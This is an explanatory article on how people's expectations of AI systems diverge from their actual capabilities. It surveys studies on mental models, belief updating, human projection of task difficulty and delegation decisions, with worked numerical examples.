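# How people's expectations of AI differ from what it can do, and how domain knowledge shapes their judgement

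## What does it mean for expectations of AI to be mismatched with its capabilities?

People's beliefs about what an AI system can do affect which tasks they give it, how closely they check its output and how they rate it afterwards. An expectation mismatch is the difference between what people believe the system can do on a task and how well it actually does. People may overestimate the system and give it work it does badly, or underestimate it and do work themselves that it would have done better. Researchers in human-computer interaction have described related gaps since the 1980s. Large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made these gaps harder to close.

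In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) observed 20 students at King's College London using Copilot, the Microsoft assistant that comes with the Edge browser. The students had used other AI assistants but not this one. They looked up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient, then planned a weekend trip with a museum and a restaurant. They commonly believed that Copilot would give the same answer if asked the same question later, as long as its sources had not changed. But a language model can produce countless different outputs from one input (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023, *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*). Someone who doesn't know this has no reason to ask twice and compare the answers, which is about the easiest check there is. When Copilot did not return what the students wanted, they often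 blamed their own prompts. They also trusted answers with citations more, but felt no need to check the citations.

### Expectation, capability and trust

An *expectation* is a person's belief, before seeing the result, about how likely an AI system is to do a given task well. Some researchers instead use the word to mean what users want from an answer. For example, *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) reports that users expressed an average of 2.91 such expectations and that the strongest model could anticipate only around 40% of them. The two senses should be kept separate because a user can correctly predict that an AI system won't give them what they want.

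*Capability* is how well a system does a task when someone measures its output against a sound standard. The standard must be sound because a score of 80% may only mean that the test items were trivially easy, as Burden (2024) observes in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*. Burden also distinguishes "performance", the result on a test, from "capability", the underlying ability, which evaluators have to infer because they cannot observe it. For someone deciding whether to hand over a task, both matter as predictions of what share of such tasks the system will get right.

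If e(t) is the success rate a person expects on tasks of type t, and c(t) is the rate the system achieves, the mismatch is

m(t) = e(t) − c(t).

A positive value means that the person expects too much of the system, and a negative value means that they expect too little. The mismatch is specific to a type of task, t, so the same person can expect too much of the same system on one type and too little on another.

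Expectations about particular tasks come from a *mental model*, a person's picture of what a system can do and how it works, which they use to predict what it will do. Subramonyam and colleagues take the idea from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman and illustrate it with a writer about to type a very long section heading. The writer imagines how the heading will look on the page, realizes it will take up too much space, and shortens it before typing it. This works because word processors are predictable. The students' belief in repeatable answers was also part of a mental model, but that model was wrong.

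An AI system's capability is *uneven*, or jagged, when it fails at some tasks people find easy and succeeds at some they find hard. Burden imagines a chess computer that can beat a world champion but lose to an amateur, and asks whether it is "good at chess". Someone who had watched it beat the champion would be unlikely to test it against the amateur.

*Trust* is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a system, while *reliance* is the behaviour of acting on its output. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) places them in a sequence from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, though other factors can intervene along the way. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Another much-cited definition treats trust as an intention. *Trust Us* compares the two definitions and connects them by proposing that people weigh the attitude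 against the risk they perceive before they form the intention.

*Over-reliance* means accepting wrong output, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct output. Lee and See give examples of both that predate chatbots. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

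### A delegation example

Suppose an assistant handles two types of task, A and B, which arrive in equal numbers. It succeeds on 95% of type A and 40% of type B. Its user succeeds on 60% of either. The share of work that comes out right depends on what she delegates:

| What the user delegates | Success on A | Success on B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| Only type A | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
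| Nothing | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Suppose she now expects the assistant to succeed about 70% of the time on both types. She is nearly right on average, since the true figure is 67.5%. But 70% is more than the 60% she manages herself on either type, so she delegates everything, and her overall success rate is ten points lower than if she had delegated only A. Her mismatch is −25 points on A and +30 points on B, and these almost cancel in the average.

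Experience may not correct her mistake. If she tracks only how often the assistant succeeds, the rate will settle near 67.5% and seem to confirm what she expected.

Another user, who expects 80% on A and 50% on B, is wrong by 15 and 10 points respectively, but still delegates A, keeps B and gets the full 77.5%. So expectations don't have to be exact to be useful for delegation, but they must correctly place the AI above or below the user's own success rate for each type of task.

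*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. If someone is well calibrated, about 70% of the tasks to which they give a 70% chance will succeed. Calibration shouldn't be the only measure, because a user who gives every task a 70% chance is well calibrated as long as the AI succeeds on about 70% of them overall. Lee and See, who apply the term to the match between a person's trust and a machine's capability, add two properties that this user's trust lacks. *Resolution* is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and *functional specificity* is how far it distinguishes between the functions of one system.

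These figures assume that the user accepts whatever the assistant produces. Suppose instead that she could recognise every failure immediately and redo the task herself with a 60% chance of success. Delegating everything would then yield 98% on A and 76% on B, or 87% overall, well above the best plan without checking. This is optimistic, because checking takes time and the tasks the assistant fails may also be hard for her. Still, it gives some idea of how much being able to tell good output from bad could help.

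### Knowing the subject and knowing the system

That ability comes largely from *domain knowledge*, meaning knowledge of the subject the AI is working on, such as medicine or bird identification. *AI literacy* is knowledge of how AI systems work and where they fail. A doctor may have a lot of domain knowledge and hardly any AI literacy, while a programmer who asks a chatbot about a rash may have the opposite. The distinction dates back at least to 1985, when *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) described a graphical statistics program that required expertise in the task but "only minimal knowledge of the computer".

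A person's rating of their own expertise is separate from their domain knowledge and AI literacy, and it may be too high or too low. In the delegation example, suppose the user believes that she succeeds on 75% of tasks when the true figure is 60%. She expects the assistant to succeed on 70%, so she keeps every task and succeeds on 60%, although her expectation of the assistant has not changed. Domain knowledge would raise her 60% success rate and help her catch failures, while AI literacy might help her see that A and B need separate expectations.

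Studies often confuse self-rated expertise with domain knowledge. A question such as "how expert are you in this field?" records a self-rating, and a researcher who treats the answer as a measure of domain knowledge can't tell whether experts judged the AI differently or whether confident people did. The wider literature is similarly imprecise. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research on fields where failure can kill or injure people. It found that terms had several meanings and that researchers most often measured the interaction through users' subjective reports, such as their perceptions and trust. The review includes mismatched expectations as one of the influences on this interaction.

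### Where the idea comes from

The marketing paper *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (Oliver, 1980) modelled satisfaction as a function of what a consumer expected and of "disconfirmation", the difference between the consumer's experience and that expectation. *Expectation Confirmation Theory*, a review by Shukla, Mishra and Dwivedi (2023), explains that disconfirmation is positive when the product seems better than expected and negative when it seems worse. A two-stage field study of flu inoculation supported Oliver's model. In 2001 Bhattacherjee adapted the theory to explain why people keep using an information system after they have tried it. Online banking was among the first applications.

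The part of this tradition most relevant to AI concerns products that are hard to assess. Shukla and colleagues describe an assimilation effect, in which consumers may rely on their initial expectations when judging complex technologies because the performance of these technologies is difficult to evaluate. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports a similar effect in users' ratings of LLMs. The theory is limited here because it defines performance as the consumer perceives it. A wrong answer that the user cannot check may count as an expectation met, so satisfaction is poor evidence that expectations match capabilities.

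In human-computer interaction, Hutchins and colleagues described two gulfs between a person and a machine. The *gulf of execution* lies between what the person wants and the commands that would make the system do it. The *gulf of evaluation* lies between what the system has done and the person's understanding of whether it served the goal. Their remedy was to let people act on visible objects. In their statistics program, the user draws a line from a column of data to the axis of a graph, looks at the plot, and erases the line if the plot is not what they wanted. They contrasted this with conversational interfaces, in which the user relies on language to act on objects that stay hidden. Chat assistants have brought back this kind of interface.

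Voice assistants on phones were the first mass-market test of people's expectations of AI. *Like Having a Really bad PA* (Luger and Sellen, 2016) reports interviews with 14 regular users of Siri, Google Now and Cortana, held between November 2014 and February 2015. Half said outright that they did not know what their assistant could do. Some felt overwhelmed by the possibilities, and others assumed there were hardly any. Almost all had begun by playing, for instance by asking for jokes, and the scripted humour led them to expect more intelligence than the assistants had. One woman remarked that Siri had "nailed the jokes" but failed to understand her requests. After a key task had failed a few times (between two and six, for most), people settled on a low opinion of the assistant. One user remembered concluding, "No, you're always going to be rubbish." People then kept the assistant for alarms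 and reminders.

Participants who described themselves as less technical tended to start with higher expectations and were more likely to blame themselves when something failed. Those with more technical knowledge expected little, forgave more and attributed failures to the technology. Users of Google Now, which they saw as a voice-operated search engine without a personality, had more accurate expectations than the rest. These findings are suggestive, but the group was small and mostly made up of British, male and Siri users. Luger and Sellen did not measure what the assistants could do, and participants rated their own technical knowledge, so the pattern may partly reflect confidence. Even so, the students with Copilot, who were using far stronger technology a decade later, still blamed themselves for its failures.

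Subramonyam and colleagues added a *gulf of envisioning* for LLMs, which comes before the other two gulfs. Before typing anything, the user has to work out what the task should be, how to word it for the model, and what output to expect. In their example, a person types "Write a toast for Taylor". A better prompt would mention the retirement party, the length, the humour and the golf, but the user can only mention these after thinking about what the toast is for. Someone who skips that thinking may accept the finished text because they have no idea of their own to compare it with. The argument is theoretical and draws on cognitive psychology rather than a new experiment. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats this gulf as a core design problem and notes that users consistently struggle to write prompts with enough detail.

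### Why general-purpose models are harder to predict

Subramonyam and colleagues compare a chatbot with a calculator. A calculator has a fixed set of functions, accepts input in one form and gives the same result each time, whereas a chatbot accepts anything the user can put into words, however vague, and its output varies. People can also see from a calculator's keys what it can and cannot do, but a chatbot's empty text box gives no hint of which tasks the model does well or badly.

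Developers cannot fully describe what their systems can do either. Tasks can be combined, as in Burden's example of solving an equation through poetry in Latin, and the number of tests needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways in which tasks can vary. Testing every combination of two features with ten settings each takes 100 cases, and with six such features it takes a million. Developers therefore have to test a sample, while an ordinary user sees only a tiny fraction of the possible tasks. That fraction isn't random, because people ask about what interests them.

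Failures also used to be easier to notice. When Siri could not handle a request, it often fell back on a web search, which annoyed Luger and Sellen's participants but at least showed them that the request had failed. An LLM's wrong answer may read much like a right one. Users also may not know which model they are using. As Seymour and colleagues describe, companies rebrand a small number of models for many apps, and users can no longer see a model's version or origin, so what they learn from one product may not hold for the next.

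People's habits of thought add to the mismatch. Seymour and colleagues point to earlier work in which users decided that a model either can or cannot do something, with nothing in between. They also cite experiments on a "general intelligence bias", in which participants saw AI agents as one unified intelligence even when the evidence suggested otherwise. Someone who pictures a single intelligence behind every answer has little reason to expect different things from type A and type B.

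## How do people infer what an AI can do from a few examples?

No one can try a chatbot on every task, so people watch it handle a few and guess about the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the *human generalization function*. It takes a question and the model's answer, and returns a person's belief about how likely the model is to get another question right. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to manage elementary mathematics but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. People then use the model where they expect it to succeed, so their guesses affect how well it does in practice.

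### Performance on the questions people choose

Developers usually test a model on a fixed set of questions. Let r(x, f) be 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let p(x) be the weight of question x in the test. The model's performance is then

Σ p(x) · r(x, f),

where the sum runs over all the questions. This works well for a system with one job, such as a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, because the reviews it meets in use will resemble those in the test.

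A chatbot's users decide for themselves what to ask. Vafa and colleagues write h(x | f) for the share of question x among the questions that people put to model f. Performance in use becomes

Σ h(x | f) · r(x, f).

Here h depends on f, because people ask different things of different models according to what they believe about each. For example, they might ask a model only the questions they think it has more than some minimum chance of answering correctly. A model can therefore do badly in use either because it is weak or because people ask it questions it is poorly suited to, and a fixed test detects only the first problem.

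### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model 1 can do nothing else. Model 2 can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Model 2 is at least as good as Model 1 on every question.

Suppose a user of Model 1 correctly works out that it can only do arithmetic, and asks it nothing else. A user of Model 2 concludes that it can do mathematics in general and asks it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally frequent, the results are:

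| | Score on a fixed test of all three kinds | What the user asks | Score in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 33% | Arithmetic | 100% |
| Model 2 | 67% | All three kinds | 67% |

Model 2 does worse only in that a larger share of its answers are wrong. For every three questions, its user gets two right answers and one wrong one, while Model 1's user gets one right answer and has to go elsewhere for calculus. Model 2 is therefore more useful unless a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

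The same reversal is possible for almost any pair of models in which one is at least as good as the other on every question. It requires only that the better model fails at least one question and the weaker model gets at least one right. If people ask the better model only a question it fails, and the weaker model only a question it gets right, the better model scores 0% in use and the weaker one 100%. A fixed test can't produce this result because it gives both models the same questions.

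The proof puts no limit on how perversely people choose questions, so it shows that reversals can happen but not how often. How often they happen depends on how people actually generalize.

### What people conclude from one answer

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey did not name any model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. Of these, 57 covered academic and professional subjects such as mathematics and law, and 22 consisted of problems meant to be hard for language models.

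In a pilot with randomly paired questions, people gave the same estimate before and after for most pairs. That is often sensible, since a right answer about a TV sitcom is hardly evidence about arithmetic, but it made random pairs an inefficient way to study how beliefs change. Over seven stages, the researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the replies so far and used it to pick pairs more likely to change people's minds. They ended up with 18,972 judgements. Beliefs changed in 43% of the 492 pairs set aside for testing, but the researchers had aimed for an even split between changed and unchanged beliefs, so this isn't an estimate of how often beliefs change in general.

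Wrong answers affected people's beliefs about a model more than right ones did. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average probability of 0.46 that people would change their beliefs about the second question after a wrong answer to the first, compared with 0.32 after a right answer. The survey replies showed the same pattern. In one pair, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to affect beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. One respondent gave the reason "The LLM had a problem with an easy question", which only makes sense if questions that are easy for people should also be easy for a model.

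BERT could also predict which of the test pairs would change people's beliefs, with an AUC of 0.81. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT assigns a higher probability to the pair that did 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple rule based only on whether the model's first answer was right reached 0.60, and adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. GPT-4 reached 0.64, but it had only ten examples to learn from while BERT had thousands, so the comparison is hardly fair.

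People's inferences are therefore regular enough to predict from the text of the questions. Before releasing a model, a developer could in principle use such predictions to find where users are likely to overestimate it.

### When mistakes are expensive

How sure should someone be before handing a question to a model? Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer costs α. If the person believes that the model has a probability b of being right, the expected gain is b − α(1 − b). This is positive when

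b > α / (1 + α).

If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, α is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If the harm is 99 times the good, the threshold is 99%. Someone who wants party game ideas might be happy with a 50% threshold, but someone asking about a drug dose should want a much higher one.

Vafa and colleagues used the same α to score how well people's beliefs fitted eight models. When a model gets a question right, the score is b, which rewards confidence. When it gets the question wrong, the score is α(1 − b), which rewards doubt, and does so more heavily when mistakes are costly. The researchers divided the total by the maximum possible, so that scores lie between 0 and 1. These are the results for three of the eight models:

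| Threshold | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models at 50% and 90%, but last at 99%, where Alpaca, a far smaller model, ranked first. The researchers concluded that larger models can give people false confidence, leading them to use the models where they shouldn't.

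The evidence for GPT-4's last place is thin, because it trailed Alpaca by only 0.013 on an estimate from 500 sampled pairs of questions. At the 99% threshold, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model gets wrong, so the score is close to the average doubt that the model would answer those questions correctly. The average belief that it would answer them correctly was a little over 60% for both models, and slightly higher for GPT-4. Someone who requires 99% confidence would not delegate at that level, so the score measures misplaced confidence and not the bad decisions that might follow from it. However, GPT-4 also fell from first place at the 50% threshold to last at 99% on a different measure, cross-entropy.

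Vafa and colleagues used BERT to simulate people's beliefs in this ranking, each from a single example, which makes the result less surprising. A more accurate model gives more right answers as examples, and right answers raise the simulated confidence both on questions the model will get right and on questions it will get wrong. Real users see more than one answer and may notice a pattern in the failures.

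All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date. The mechanism may well still apply to newer models, because any model that is usually right gives people some reason to trust it on the questions it gets wrong.

### How beliefs change over many answers

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) gave people much more evidence than a single answer. Its 240 American participants worked with an AI assistant on ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about pictures, with the three tasks in random order. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. For each question, participants either answered it themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was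 to be right next time.

Participants carried some of their confidence in the assistant from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher their confidence was at the end of one task, they began the next about 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who started the grammar task after the picture questions, where the assistant was nearly always right, would tend to expect more of it than someone who had just watched it do poorly on travel plans.

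Some of this could come from people who give high estimates whatever they see. But the assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate, as long as the researchers left participants' reported beliefs out of the calculation. Since the order of the tasks was random, this suggests that people's experience on one task affected what they expected on the next.

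Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over from one subject to another as irrational, which seems too strict. If an assistant's abilities are related, its record on travel questions is some evidence of how well it handles grammar. The experiment deliberately made these abilities unrelated, but participants could not have known that.

Within each task, the researchers compared participants with a Bayesian, meaning someone who revises beliefs exactly as much as probability theory requires. Their benchmark, the Beta-Binomial model, treats a belief as if it rested on an imaginary record of earlier answers. If p is the starting belief and S is the length of the imaginary record, the new belief should be

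(S × p + right answers) / (S + right answers + wrong answers).

A woman who starts at 60% with an S of 10 is treated as if she had already seen six right answers and four wrong ones. If the assistant's next answer is wrong, she has six right out of eleven and should drop to 54.5%. If it is right, she has seven out of eleven and should rise to 63.6%. With an S of 1, her starting estimate would count for only as much as one answer, so a single mistake should take her down to 30%.

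To infer S, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe if the assistant's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Someone at 60% who expects to fall to 30% after a mistake has an S of 1. The researchers could then compare each person's changes in belief with what the strength of their own starting beliefs implied, at least where their replies were consistent enough to use. On average, participants moved in the right direction but only 52% as far as they should have. At that rate, the estimate of the woman with an S of 10 would fall by 2.8 points after a mistake instead of 5.5.

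This average doesn't reflect a half-sized step after every answer, because people usually left the slider where it was and occasionally moved it by about the right amount. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the reported beliefs had not moved at all after feedback. Where beliefs did move, the slope was about 0.95, close to the full Bayesian step.

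It is unclear why so many reports did not change. Some people may have been stubborn, while others may have thought a three-point change was too small to bother reporting. The figure of 0.95 excludes every report that did not change, so it does not prove that people learn well. Participants who never moved the slider in 30 questions ended each task about 30 points away from the assistant's true accuracy on average, compared with 21 points for everyone else.

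Reacting more strongly to wrong answers need not be a bias. Someone who expects a right answer learns more from a wrong one, so the woman in the worked example, who starts at 60%, should lower her estimate by 5.5 points after a wrong answer but raise it by only 3.6 after a right one. However, even after Biswas and colleagues accounted for how surprising the answer was, people in the reanalysis were still slightly less likely to revise their estimate after a right answer than after a wrong one. One possible reason is that people near the top of the scale had little room to raise their estimates.

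People's beliefs were also linked to their behaviour, as they must be for the human generalization function to matter in practice. In Biswas and colleagues' original analysis, ten extra points of belief in the assistant were associated with about 20% higher odds of using its answer, while ten extra points of self-confidence were associated with about 14% lower odds.

These participants saw the correct answer after every question, but chatbot users often don't. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations and found that 79% of the failures were invisible, meaning that the user gave no overt sign of a problem. They then replaced the original replies, from around 2024, with replies from three current models. Failures became much rarer, but the vast majority of those that remained were still invisible. A silent user may have spotted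 the mistake and moved on, but anyone who missed it had no reason to lower their expectations.

### One ability or several?

People's judgements of an assistant carry over between tasks, which suggests that they see it as generally good or generally poor. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*. They had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, each set on art history, video games, cities or mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI and human partners with similar scores on each topic. Two thirds of the participants learned the real scores after each set.

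Participants who got no feedback expected an AI partner to beat them by an average of 3.0 questions out of 12, and a human partner by 0.8. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their estimate for a human partner but hardly changed it for an AI. Feedback made estimates more accurate, mostly within the first four to six sets. Even after all 16 sets, participants still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than human partners who had done equally well.

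Kelly and colleagues used *item response theory* to see how participants pictured their partner's abilities. This method from educational testing separates how able people are from how hard the questions are. The expected score depends on a − d, where a is the person's ability and d is the difficulty of the question set. Researchers normally estimate both from test results, but this study estimated them from participants' guesses about the partner, so a was the ability a participant attributed to the partner. One version of the model used a single ability for the partner. Another used four, one for each topic, and estimated how strongly they were correlated.

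The version with four abilities better predicted guesses that the researchers had held back, for both AI and human partners, so people did notice that an AI could be better at some topics than others. But they also showed the "general intelligence bias" mentioned earlier, expecting an AI's abilities to be much more strongly correlated than a person's, although the real scores varied across topics in almost the same way for both.

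The bias is easiest to see with the less accurate AI partners. After the first round of feedback, participants lowered their estimates by similar amounts on all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates had already been too low. By the end, they still thought the AI's accuracy varied less between topics than it did, and their estimates stayed close to its overall average. This is one way the user in the earlier delegation example could come to expect 70% on both types of task.

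The workers took part in January 2023, only two months after the release of ChatGPT, and trivia is a narrow test. The researchers also picked language models separately for each topic to match human partners' scores, so the AI partners had a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. A single real model may be more uneven across topics, in which case people who expect it to be about equally good at everything would make larger errors.

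### When a right answer is poor evidence

People who can define a metaphor can usually recognise one too, but a language model may define metaphor correctly and then do badly at deciding which texts contain one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) uses this example to show how generalising from one test to another can go wrong with language models.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that an exam covering only a small part of a subject can reveal whether students understand it because their misunderstandings take familiar forms, so examiners can choose questions that expose them. A model that misunderstands a concept in a way no person would may answer all of those questions correctly. The paper calls such cases "potemkins", after fake villages, and reports high rates of them even in models that score highly on conventional benchmarks.

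Vafa and colleagues found similar cases with Llama-2, a model from Meta. It solved an economics problem that involved a calculation but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of players who swapped positions in a soccer match, then failed on a problem with almost the same wording. Survey respondents who saw the right answers became more confident that the model would correctly answer the questions it failed.

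In a small comparison, the researchers also showed respondents answers to chemistry and logic questions, without saying whether a person or a language model had given them, and asked them to predict whether the same source would get another question right. When respondents were confident of a right answer, they were correct more often about people than about models. Only 15 people supplied the human answers, so this result is suggestive at best.

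A model's explanations of its own answers do not seem to help people much in predicting its other answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Even someone who drew the right conclusion from every answer might need to see many answers to judge what an AI system can do. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a system's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge. The system is reliable near a pylon and less so in the middle of a long span. Suppose half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones. Averaged over the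 distance she walks, the span she is on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres long. Similarly, a task that could fall anywhere is more likely to fall in a large gap in the system's knowledge than in a small one.

Doubling the number of pylons would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge would be safer, but the walker would still spend 80% of her time on the longer spans. Gans suggests that this is why surprising failures persist as benchmark scores improve.

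If users knew which tasks an AI was reliable on, they could use it for those and avoid the others. The AI might then be worth having even if using it without that knowledge were too risky. Users have to learn from experience where it is reliable. In Gans's model, even a sophisticated learner does this slowly when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. Gans chose the model's mathematics for convenience, so it can't be used to estimate how many examples the user of a real system would need.

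## Do people expect AI to find hard what humans find hard?

The survey respondent who lost confidence in a model because it "had a problem with an easy question" meant a question that is easy for people. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) uses the term *human projection* for people's tendency to assume that whatever predicts human performance, such as how hard people find a task, also predicts AI performance. If the tasks an AI system does well aren't the ones people find easy, this assumption will lead people to expect too much of it on some tasks and too little on others.

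### How human projection works

Dreyfuss and Raux start from how people judge one another. Someone's chance of solving a problem rises with their ability and falls with the problem's difficulty. Failing an easy problem is therefore strong evidence of low ability, because even weak students solve most of them, and solving a hard problem is strong evidence of high ability, because few weak students do.

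Suppose that a solver is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong solver gets 96% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak solver gets 80% and 20%. An observer who sees a single result should conclude the following:

| What the observer sees | Chance that the solver is strong | Expected success on another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| Success on an easy problem | 55% | 42% |
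| Success on a hard problem | 75% | 50% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 33% | 33% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 17% | 27% |

This is sensible reasoning about people. It goes wrong when the observer applies it to an AI system and still uses "easy" and "hard" in the human sense. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, the difficulty that someone thinks a task has for an AI is

λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI),

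where λ, the degree of projection, lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, people assume that AI finds hard exactly what humans find hard. One way to arrive at this formula is to suppose that people start from human difficulty and adjust it using what they know about the AI. The less reliable that knowledge is, the larger λ becomes.

The model predicts that people who haven't yet seen an AI's results will expect it to do worse on problems that humans find harder. It also predicts that seeing the AI fail an easy problem will lower their confidence more than seeing it fail a hard one, and that seeing it solve a hard problem will raise their confidence more than seeing it solve an easy one.

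### What people expected of ChatGPT in mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux tested these predictions on 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for school students. Adults recruited online got 67% right on average, and ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version) got 82%. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT's accuracy was unrelated to difficulty. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level, including those that nearly everyone solved.

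In the main experiment, 911 participants tried ten of the problems and estimated how likely ChatGPT was to have solved each one. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. For every 10 points of difficulty, expectations fell by 6.7 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT, although ChatGPT's real accuracy hardly changed. Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. Like the user in the earlier delegation example, they were nearly right on average (80%, against a true 82%) but wrong about both kinds of task, expecting too much on the easiest problems and too little on the hardest.

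Some of the gentler slope for ChatGPT seems to come from a belief that machines are good at mathematics, so it may be weak evidence that people project only partly. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans, expectations of humans fell by only 3.5 points for every 10 points of difficulty.

The researchers then showed participants one result on another problem. The estimates imply that a success by ChatGPT on a hard problem raised confidence about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered it only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Difficulty may have mattered less after a failure because participants, who were predicting performance on a hard problem, found a failure on another hard problem more relevant.

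### Why people hand over everything or nothing

If an employer knows how well her staff do easy and hard tasks, and she projects human difficulty completely onto an AI, the only thing she has to learn about it is its overall ability. If it is more capable than her staff, she will think it better at everything, and if it is less capable, worse at everything, so she will never believe that it is better only at the hard tasks.

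Dreyfuss and Raux designed an experiment in which expecting AI to find hard what humans find hard would lower the success rate. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. With equal numbers of easy and hard problems, it is best to give the AI only the hard ones. This gives an overall success rate of 72%, compared with 66% if the AI does every problem and 50.5% if people do.

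Suppose the employer happens to start with the best plan, giving the AI only the hard problems. It solves 66% of them, far more than the 23% humans solve, so she concludes that it is very able. Under the simplest version of item response theory, the method from educational testing described earlier, a solver who gets 66% of these hard problems right should get about 96% of the easy ones right. She therefore gives the AI the easy problems too. It scores 66% on those as well, but she still looks for one level of ability that explains both results. The best fit implies about 90% on easy problems and 42% on hard ones. Both figures are above the human rates, so she keeps the AI for everything.

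If she had started by giving it only the easy problems, its 66% would have looked poor next to the human 78%, and she would have stopped using it altogether. An employer who never tries the AI gets no evidence, so she can stay pessimistic indefinitely. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, under complete projection, using AI for only one of the two kinds of task is never stable, because the results will lead the employer towards using it for both or neither.

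In the experiment, participants made 60 decisions, half on easy problems and half on hard ones. Each time, they gave the problem to a person or to the AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. They then decided who should handle a final batch of each type. For 59 participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other 58, it was a "black box" with no human features. With Morgan, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% with the black box. Only 55% made the best choice with Morgan, compared with 73% with the black box.

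Most participants made the best choice even with Morgan, so complete projection describes at most a minority. Some of the others may have been unlucky. If someone gives 15 easy problems to the AI and 15 to people, the AI will do at least as well as the people by chance about 30% of the time. But luck is a poor explanation for the difference between the two groups, because the success rates were the same in both.

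The black box also lowered participants' initial expectations, but the difference in full adoption remained about as large after the researchers controlled for this. The evidence for an increase in best choices is weaker. An earlier sample of 309 people also showed less full adoption with the black box, but no increase in best choices, which Dreyfuss and Raux attribute to participants misjudging which problems people found hard. They labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second, smaller sample.

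### Mistakes that no person would make

People may also judge an AI's mistakes by how human they seem. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to an answer in a library that staff have checked. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install the seat, or on the best brand of baby food. Both answers are useless to her, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

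In one study, 905 current or expecting parents saw five real exchanges with the chatbot Dewey, three with useful answers and two with useless ones. One group saw useless answers that other parents had rated as reasonable misunderstandings. The other group saw answers that were equally useless but less reasonable. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. In the group that saw reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% in the other group. Over the next three weeks, only 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used it.

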